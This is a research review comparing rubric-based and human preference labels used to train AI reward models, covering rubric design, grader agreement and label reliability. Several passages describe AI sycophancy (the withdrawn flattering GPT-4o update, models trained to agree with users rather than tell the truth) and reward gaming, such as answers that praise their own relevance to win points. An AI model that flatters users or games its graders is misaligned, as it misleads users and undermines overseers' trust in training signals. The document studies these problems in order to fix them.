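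The developers' choices can also be a poor record of their preferences, because people may accept the first code suggestion without really looking at the second. Mittal and colleagues therefore kept only the code-completion cases in which the developer had accepted the second suggestion, which makes the remaining choices more meaningful.

The researchers then estimated which qualities influenced the choices. In chat, developers cared less than the model judges about explanations of the code and more about detail specific to their problem. When editing or completing code, they valued clear, explicit code more than the judges did. The study compared developers with model judges rather than contractors, but its results suggest that a single set of weights for "good code" would suit some situations better than others.

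### Flattery and the case for overruling readers

Critics and defenders of rubrics can both find support in this evidence. Critics argue that graders reward whatever they can tick off and miss voice, surprise and judgment. The Reddit winners and Skywork's failure on literary passages fit that argument. Defenders reply that readers who vote immediately favor length, polish and flattery, so a written standard should sometimes overrule their votes.

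The defenders' case is easiest to make where an answer could harm someone else. The arena's strong penalty for refusals comes largely from pairs in which one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. The person who asked may be satisfied with an answer that complied. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a reward model, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no measurable loss on other tests.

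Flattery is a harder case because the person it may harm is the reader. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sharma and others showing that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. Training on those preferences can lead a model to agree with users rather than tell the truth. The human labels that Sharma's team analyzed came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, not from users rating their own conversations, so flattery can appeal to graders too, at least when their instructions leave "helpful" largely undefined. Defenders of rubrics need one that specifically addresses flattery, as the rules in OpenAI's Project Lily later did.

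The best-known failure involved readers' own feedback. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

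Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

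This supports the defenders' claim that users' immediate approval can push a model in a bad direction. It does not prove that a rubric would have done better, because OpenAI did not describe its main reward signal in enough detail to show how much of it came from contractors following written rules. The expert testers' warning also looks more like the kind of judgment critics want to protect. The testers had noticed something the formal tests had no category for, and their vague unease was given less weight than a favorable number.

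A rule against flattery is hard for a grader to apply because when a model praises a user's business plan, the plan may be good. Gaebler and colleagues address this by having a model answer the same prompt again with the user's opinion removed. If the substance of the answer changes, the first answer was probably following the user's opinion. A contractor who sees only the original conversation can't make that comparison and has to guess whether the praise is flattery.

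Their experiment suggests that an explicit penalty can reduce flattery. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave, into a rubric of 329 items and estimated the weight of the relevant items from models' rankings of answers. The resulting reward included an incentive for flattery. When they changed that incentive to a penalty, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of the training. Models did all the grading, so it is unknown whether contractors could apply such a rule as reliably.

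### Immediate liking, later satisfaction and expert assessment

Much of the argument about who is right comes from using "good" to mean different things. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job to sell handmade furniture. They may give an enthusiastic answer a thumbs-up at once, then wish a year later that the chatbot had asked about savings and customers. An accountant could have noticed the omission on the first day, but might also have undervalued how much the person wanted to leave.

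The first reaction is the easiest to collect, and the arena votes, Reddit upvotes and thumbs-up ratings all roughly record it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) shows how convincing that reaction can be. People wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI-generated version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and just over half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

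The writers were the best available judges of what they had meant to say. But such a paragraph is written to tell other people what the writer thinks, and the paper's main concern is that AI assistance distorts how readers see the writer and the opinion. A writer can be pleased with a text that gives others the wrong impression, and would find out only later, if at all.

Later satisfaction is much harder to measure, since a company would have to return to users after they had acted on an answer. None of the studies of arena votes, fiction or code did this. Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference, including that it stays stable over time and predicts what the person chooses to do. A single vote can't show either. Asking a sample of users again a week later would show how often first reactions last, although people who had followed bad advice might not yet know it was bad.

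Expert assessment can identify problems before they cause harm, particularly where readers can't check the answer themselves. It gives less reason to overrule readers about a short story. If general readers enjoy prose that creative writing graduates find full of clichés, the readers haven't made the kind of error that someone makes by trusting a false medical claim. A company might reasonably let experts judge answers about drug interactions and let readers judge bedtime stories, but this is difficult with a general rubric that scores both on the same axes.

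The distinction also affects how to interpret disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that personalized models make sense if people want different things, but that the company should fix the question if people merely understood "helpful" differently. Likewise, if the rubric told a contractor to judge long-term usefulness and a reader voted on a first impression, the two could disagree and both be right.

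### What the public thinks of OpenAI's standard

A company can also check its written standard against public opinion. For *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. It found that they largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they didn't.

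According to LLMBase (2025), an AI news site, participants ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their preferences, and overall agreement with the Model Spec was 80%. This is reassuring, but chance alone would produce 50% agreement if the figure counts pairs of answers, and many people may reject some principles even when average agreement is high.

OpenAI generated the survey's prompts artificially, to cover situations in which values matter, so participants ranked answers to questions they had not asked and were not quite readers in the sense used here. Their views are better evidence of what the public would want a chatbot to do in general than of whether someone with a real problem would find an answer useful. The survey also did not test whether contractors' labels follow the Model Spec.

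OpenAI kept the final decision. It turned the disagreements into proposals and, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence but did not have authority. This arrangement is defensible, since about 1,000 people can't speak for every user and some popular requests could be unsafe. But it also means high agreement with the revised document partly reflects which objections OpenAI chose to accept.

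A related OpenAI dataset comes closer to comparing rubrics with readers' judgments. Participants ranked answers, then rated six criteria that an answer might meet, from −10 (something to avoid) to 10 (something to do). They could also write and rate their own criteria. OpenAI's post about the data analyzes the criteria but not the rankings. Scoring the ranked answers against each participant's own criteria would show how often people prefer an answer that scores poorly on those criteria. The ratings might match the rankings too closely, though, because participants rated the criteria just after choosing a favorite answer.

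## Changes to rubrics and grading meant to close the gap

A company whose labels differ from readers' judgments can replace the rubric's criteria, reweight them, reword them, or change how graders work through them. Researchers have tested versions of most of these changes, but usually with language models as graders. A rubric that helps a model grader might do less for a human contractor, who may skim when tired but may also know things the rubric leaves out.

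### Checklists written by experts

A general guideline such as "be correct and complete" leaves each grader to work out what a complete answer to a particular question should contain. With a prompt-specific checklist, an expert works that out in advance. HealthBench uses such checklists for 5,000 health conversations. Its developers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

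Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, describe a similar procedure for law and finance. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work:

1. The expert writes a question and 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria for judging the answer.
2. For each criterion, the expert chooses one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level's range. Meeting a critically important criterion earns 8 to 10 points, and a slightly detrimental fault costs 1 to 3.
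3. A second expert reviews and edits the list. An automated check then looks for criteria that break the design rules, for example by combining two requirements in one.
4. An independent expert marks each criterion in the final list "agree" or "disagree".

Suppose the checklist for a tax question has three desirable items worth 9, 6 and 5 points, and a 3-point penalty for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. An answer that meets the first and third items but discusses the irrelevant section gets 9 + 5 − 3 = 11 points out of 20.

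Agreement on whether the criteria were valid was 93.9%, but applying them was harder. When two experts graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.589. Agreement between the experts and the better model graders was about the same. The 93.9% is not corrected for chance, so it isn't directly comparable with the kappa. Neither figure shows that a client would find the higher-scoring answer more useful.

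*RubricBench* measures how often model graders using checklists agree with recorded preferences. Gemini 3 Flash picked the recorded winner 58.0% of the time with checklists it wrote itself and 85.3% with human-written ones. Six other models gained between 22 and 28 percentage points from the same change.

One of the benchmark's examples suggests why. A user types "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human-written checklist gives credit for noticing that the rate is missing and asking for it. The generated checklist gives credit for correct arithmetic on an assumed rate, so a grader who follows it has to prefer the answer that uses a made-up rate of 3%.

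The difference would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers selected difficult ones, including many where the losing answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. They also compared human-written checklists with generated ones, not with the general guidelines most contractors use. Experts don't always write better rubrics than models do. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, even rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge won 40% of their comparisons, more than the human-written ones did.

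Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared specific criteria with general ones in *Rubrics as Rewards*, using a model as the grader. They trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on checklists. A fixed list for every prompt, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that generic criteria miss what a particular question requires. That is probably right, but the fixed list weighted all its items equally, while the prompt-specific criteria had different weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of specificity.

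They also compared sources of checklists, training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others:

| What the reward was based on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A score from 1 to 10, with no checklist | 23.9% |
| A score from 1 to 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A checklist a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

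The model trained on physicians' checklists did no better than the one trained on model-written checklists, even though the test scored answers against physicians' checklists, which should have favored the first model. If this result holds elsewhere, an expert could write one good answer to each prompt and have a model turn it into a checklist.

The main practical weakness of expert checklists is their cost. PRBench has about 18 criteria per task. At that rate, a dataset with 40,000 prompts, roughly the size of HelpSteer3, would need about 700,000 criteria.

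### Rubrics inferred from comparisons

Developers already have large collections of preference labels, so a cheaper approach is to work backward from the labels to the criteria that would explain them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, do this in four steps:

1. They show a language model a prompt, the answers and which answer won.
2. The model writes criteria that explain the result. Some are hard rules taken from the prompt, such as a word limit, and others are broader principles, such as sound reasoning.
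3. The same model judges the answers again using the criteria, this time without being told which one won. The researchers keep the criteria only if the model picks the recorded winner.
4. They train one model to write criteria from a prompt alone and another to judge answers using those criteria.

The third step makes the method circular because it removes the criteria most likely to reveal a bad label. Suppose graders chose a padded 400-word answer over a direct 50-word one because it looked thorough. The researchers would keep a rubric that rewards "thorough background" because it reproduces the label, and discard one that rewards "a direct answer without padding" because it favors the other answer.

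A rubric that has no effect on the model's choice can also pass the check. If the model would pick the recorded winner 70% of the time without a rubric, about 70% of such rubrics will pass.

For scientific and medical prompts, Liu and colleagues used existing reward models, rather than human judges, to choose the best and worst answers. A rubric inferred from those pairs explains a reward model's preferences, and if that model favors longer answers, the rubric may count length as a strength.

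One eight-billion-parameter judge model averaged 70.1% across a set of benchmarks, 8.4 points above the best comparable model. On HelpSteer3, whose labels came from human graders, its lead was only 1.8 points. Much of the gain came from tests of whether an answer follows explicit instructions, where it is easier to write down what makes one answer better.

Inferred rubrics may be more useful for inspecting labels than for replacing graders. If the criteria that best explain a dataset include "uses headings" or "sounds confident", the company has learned something about its graders or guidelines. But someone has to decide which criteria the company wants.

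In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria during training to avoid depending on old labels. They start with human-written checklists. At each step, a language model compares answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version and lists differences the checklist doesn't cover. It then turns the important differences into new, weighted criteria and removes duplicates. Eight pairs of answers typically yield about eight new criteria.

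In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the checklist gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same full marks as one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two answers shows the difference. The method can also catch tricks that appear only during training, such as an answer containing the claim that its own advice is "the most relevant".

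Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 8% over training with the original checklists alone. However, the method relies on a model's judgments, rather than graders' past choices, to determine which differences matter and how much, and no person checks the new criteria before they affect training.

### How close inferred rubrics come to human ones

In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far inferred criteria can replace human-written ones. They had a model compare winning and losing answers in HelpSteer3 to build a shared collection of about 1,000 criteria, rather than write a new rubric for every prompt. Their system learns a weight for each criterion and selects up to six for a given prompt. After each round of learning, the model writes new criteria for the pairs that the system still ranks incorrectly or ranks correctly by only a small margin.

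On RubricBench, a model grader picked the recorded winner 59.0% of the time with criteria it wrote itself and 83.1% of the time with human-written criteria. With the learned collection, it scored 82.8%, which reduced the gap with human-written criteria from 24.1 points to 0.3.

The learned and human-written criteria had similar accuracy but led to different verdicts on 26.8% of pairs. If their errors were independent, they would differ on about 28%, so their errors were almost unrelated. For example, when a user asked for help polishing a personal statement, the learned criteria favored a neat list of suggestions, while the human-written rubric required a revised statement, which is what the user wanted. In other cases, the human-written rubric led to the wrong verdict, such as favoring a longer email with material nobody had requested.

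The finding has two limits. First, RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, the dataset that supplied the learned criteria. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with the test, but graders following the same NVIDIA guidelines still produced labels in both the training and test data. Second, on three more general benchmarks, the model grader averaged 87.2% with the learned criteria and 87.0% with no rubric. The criteria seem to help mainly on pairs chosen to be misleading.

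Models did all the grading in these experiments. A contractor given six criteria chosen by the system might apply them quite differently, particularly if one seemed irrelevant to the prompt.

### Weights that developers can see and change

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so a developer who discovers that it gives flattery high scores can't easily correct this. Gaebler and colleagues built a system that computes the score as a weighted sum of grades for separate behaviors, and the developer can read and change each weight.

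The researchers fitted the initial weights to rankings that a language model made under Anthropic's constitution, using 89 of the rubric's 329 items. Models produced both the grades and the rankings, though the researchers could have used human labels.

The researchers did this separately for three models. The constitution discourages flattery, and the fitted weight on it was negative for GPT-OSS, but it was close to zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. With ordinary preference labels, the incentive to flatter in Gemma's rankings could easily have gone unnoticed.

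Next, the researchers changed the flattery weight, picked the highest-scoring candidate answer for each prompt and trained the model on those answers. They then asked each model to rate the same text from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models but did not close it. Gaebler and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to errors in grading flattery.

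When the researchers increased the weight on helpfulness for requests that could cause harm, the models became more helpful but also more harmful. Making the weights visible doesn't remove the conflict between goals, so developers still have to choose a balance, though they can do so without collecting new labels.

Separate criteria can also limit which biases a reward model learns. Gaebler and colleagues altered labels to increasingly favor job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the language models they trained, but rubric-based ones mostly did not. The rubric measured whether a model treated men and women differently but not which group benefited, so the reward model had no direct way to favor stereotypes.

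This protection depends on what the rubric includes. If it omits a behavior, developers have no weight to adjust, and training may increase that behavior because it tends to occur alongside one that earns points. The experiments also only involved choosing among existing answers. Full reinforcement learning would give a model more opportunity to exploit errors in the grades.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) sets weights by working out which ones would explain each person's overall choices, given that person's ratings of separate qualities. Suppose a grader picks an answer that leads by one point on accuracy and trails by two on clarity. If the grader is adding up weighted scores, accuracy must count more than twice as much as clarity, and each further choice narrows the range of possible weights.

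The paper tests this on 80 people from the MultiPref dataset, using up to eight choices from each. A grader's choices can contradict each other. If one choice implies that accuracy counts for more than clarity, but the grader then picks an answer that leads by one point on clarity and trails by one on accuracy, no set of weights fits both choices. A company could use such cases to find graders whose overall judgments depend on something the criteria leave out. The paper concludes that even when some weights fit, developers still need to check them against the person's other judgments.

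The weights given to criteria matter a great deal in some systems. When Sun and colleagues kept the same selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. The effect is much larger than in the earlier experiments on weighting, probably because Sun and colleagues' system learns the criteria and weights together and uses the weights to reduce the influence of criteria that are only slightly relevant.

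### Clearer wording and examples

Rewording a rubric is the cheapest change a company can make. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested several edits on student essays and on answers to detailed instructions. They added sample texts with scores, supplied more context, and had the model grade each criterion separately instead of all at once. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the model's scores matched existing human scores. Tau is 1 when two graders rank the texts in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

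The edits helped in most cases, but not all. For word choice on one essay question, GPT-4o's tau rose from 0.439 when it graded all criteria together to 0.554 when it graded each one separately with examples and context. For the same criterion, Llama 3.1's tau was higher with separate grading alone (0.547) than with examples and context added (0.507).

On the instruction-following task, GPT-4o reached 0.167 when it checked all the requirements at once, 0.464 when it checked them separately, and 0.536 when it gave a single overall score. Huynh and colleagues suggest that counting the share of requirements met does not account for some requirements mattering more than others.

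The models were given the edited rubrics, but the human scores came from people who had used the original wording, so these results don't show whether the edits would improve a contractor's judgment. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wu and Quinn in which concrete examples made human graders more accurate when they lacked relevant knowledge. That study fits the situation of many contractors better than the experiments on models do.

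Another approach is to rewrite only the clauses that graders interpret differently. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five model graders apply a rubric and identified the clauses the graders disagreed about most. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then clarified those clauses. As a control, it also edited the same number of other clauses, chosen at random.

On a set of news summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised chance-corrected agreement among the model graders by 0.069, from 0.577, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement showed an effect by the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. On all three, agreement with people was slightly lower after the clarifications than after the random edits, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

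A clarification can settle a dispute wrongly, for example by defining "relevant" as on topic when readers care more about usefulness. The editor in this experiment was given the model graders' reasons but no human judgments, so it had no evidence of which interpretation people preferred.

Removing disputed criteria may work better than rewriting them. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) estimates how consistently model graders apply each criterion and keeps the more reliable ones. According to Han and Kim, this raised agreement with human labels on JudgmentBench, the set of legal tasks. The company risks losing a criterion that is important but hard to apply, such as depth of analysis.

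*PReMISE* (2026) used model graders to compare several ways of producing rubrics. One method produced the highest agreement among graders, but another method's rubrics led to the most accurate predictions of recorded preferences. No method was best on every measure.

### When a bad rubric is worse than none

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, measured how much damage a poor rubric can do. For each pair of answers, a small model wrote five rubrics, and GPT-5 rated their quality. The researchers then took 300 pairs that had at least one good and one poor rubric and tested how often two model graders picked the better answer:

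| Rubric used | Grader based on Tulu 3 | Grader based on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated high quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

With a poor rubric, both graders did more than 10 points worse than with none. The drop was this large partly because of how the researchers defined quality. GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the other one, so a "low-quality" rubric often pointed to the wrong answer. The experiment still shows that the model graders followed bad criteria even when they would have judged correctly without them.

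Kawabata and Sugawara train a grader to decide whether a rubric is helpful or misleading before using it, and to ignore misleading ones. Together with a model trained to write better rubrics, this raised the Qwen3 grader's accuracy on one benchmark from 81.3% to 87.8%.

LEGALREWARDBENCH let law students override the rubric for serious professional errors, and a company could give its contractors a similar option. If contractors recorded each override and the reason for it, the company would learn where the rubric fails. But the labels would be less consistent, and some contractors might override rules simply because they disliked them.

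### Making the overall judgment first

NVIDIA's graders score separate qualities before they compare the answers, so the rubric has already directed their attention by the time they choose. A company could reverse the order by having graders read both answers and pick the better one before they see the criteria and fill in the scores. The company would keep both the choices and the scores and examine the pairs where they conflict.

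A grader who chooses between two stories before scoring them might prefer the short, funny one and then give the longer, duller one more points for completeness and clarity. That would suggest the rubric leaves out something the grader values. If the grader scored the stories first, they might choose the longer one to stay consistent with the scores.

The weakness is that the same pressure also works in reverse. Someone who has already picked an answer may adjust the scores to justify it, which would hide the conflicts the company wants to find. Giving the two tasks to different people avoids this but costs more, and some conflicts will then reflect differences between people rather than problems with the rubric.

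The closest evidence on human graders comes from Balagopalan and colleagues' study of dress codes and similar rules. In a small test, reversing the order of the questions made no significant difference. Those graders were checking for violations, which depends less on taste than choosing between two stories does.

Gunjal and colleagues tested a related change with model graders. In one version, the grader checked each criterion and a formula combined the results. In another, the grader read all the criteria and gave a single score, and this version did best overall. NVIDIA's helpfulness rating already works similarly, with the rubric as guidance and the final weighing left to the grader.

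### Repeating items to test consistency

A company can also show graders some pairs of answers twice, several days apart, with the order reversed the second time. If a grader picks a different answer the second time, the first label was less certain than it looked.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzes physicians' yes-or-no verdicts on whether answers met particular criteria. Only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts came from some physicians being stricter overall, and 15.8% came from differences between criteria. The remaining 81.8% includes physicians' disagreements about particular cases and their own inconsistency. It may also include real differences between answers, since the statistical model has no separate term for them. Training physicians to be equally strict would therefore change little, but a company can't tell how much of the remaining variation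 is inconsistency unless the same physicians grade some items more than once.

Repeated judgments can be converted into a rough estimate of reliability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same answer again 68.0% of the time after three days. If a person picks their usual favorite with probability p each time, and every pair is equally difficult, the chance of two matching choices is:

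p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

This gives p = 0.8, so a single label would record the grader's usual preference about four times in five. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and a grader who remembers the first choice may repeat it, which would make the estimate too high.

Showing graders the same pair twice is better for checking a rubric or a whole workforce than for judging one contractor. With 25 repeated pairs, a contractor whose true consistency is 68% could easily score anywhere from about 50% to 86%. A company could compare two versions of a rubric by giving each to a large group of graders and seeing which group reverses fewer choices. But a grader who always picks the longer answer will never reverse a choice, so the company would also need to compare the labels with the judgments of people who wanted the answers for themselves.
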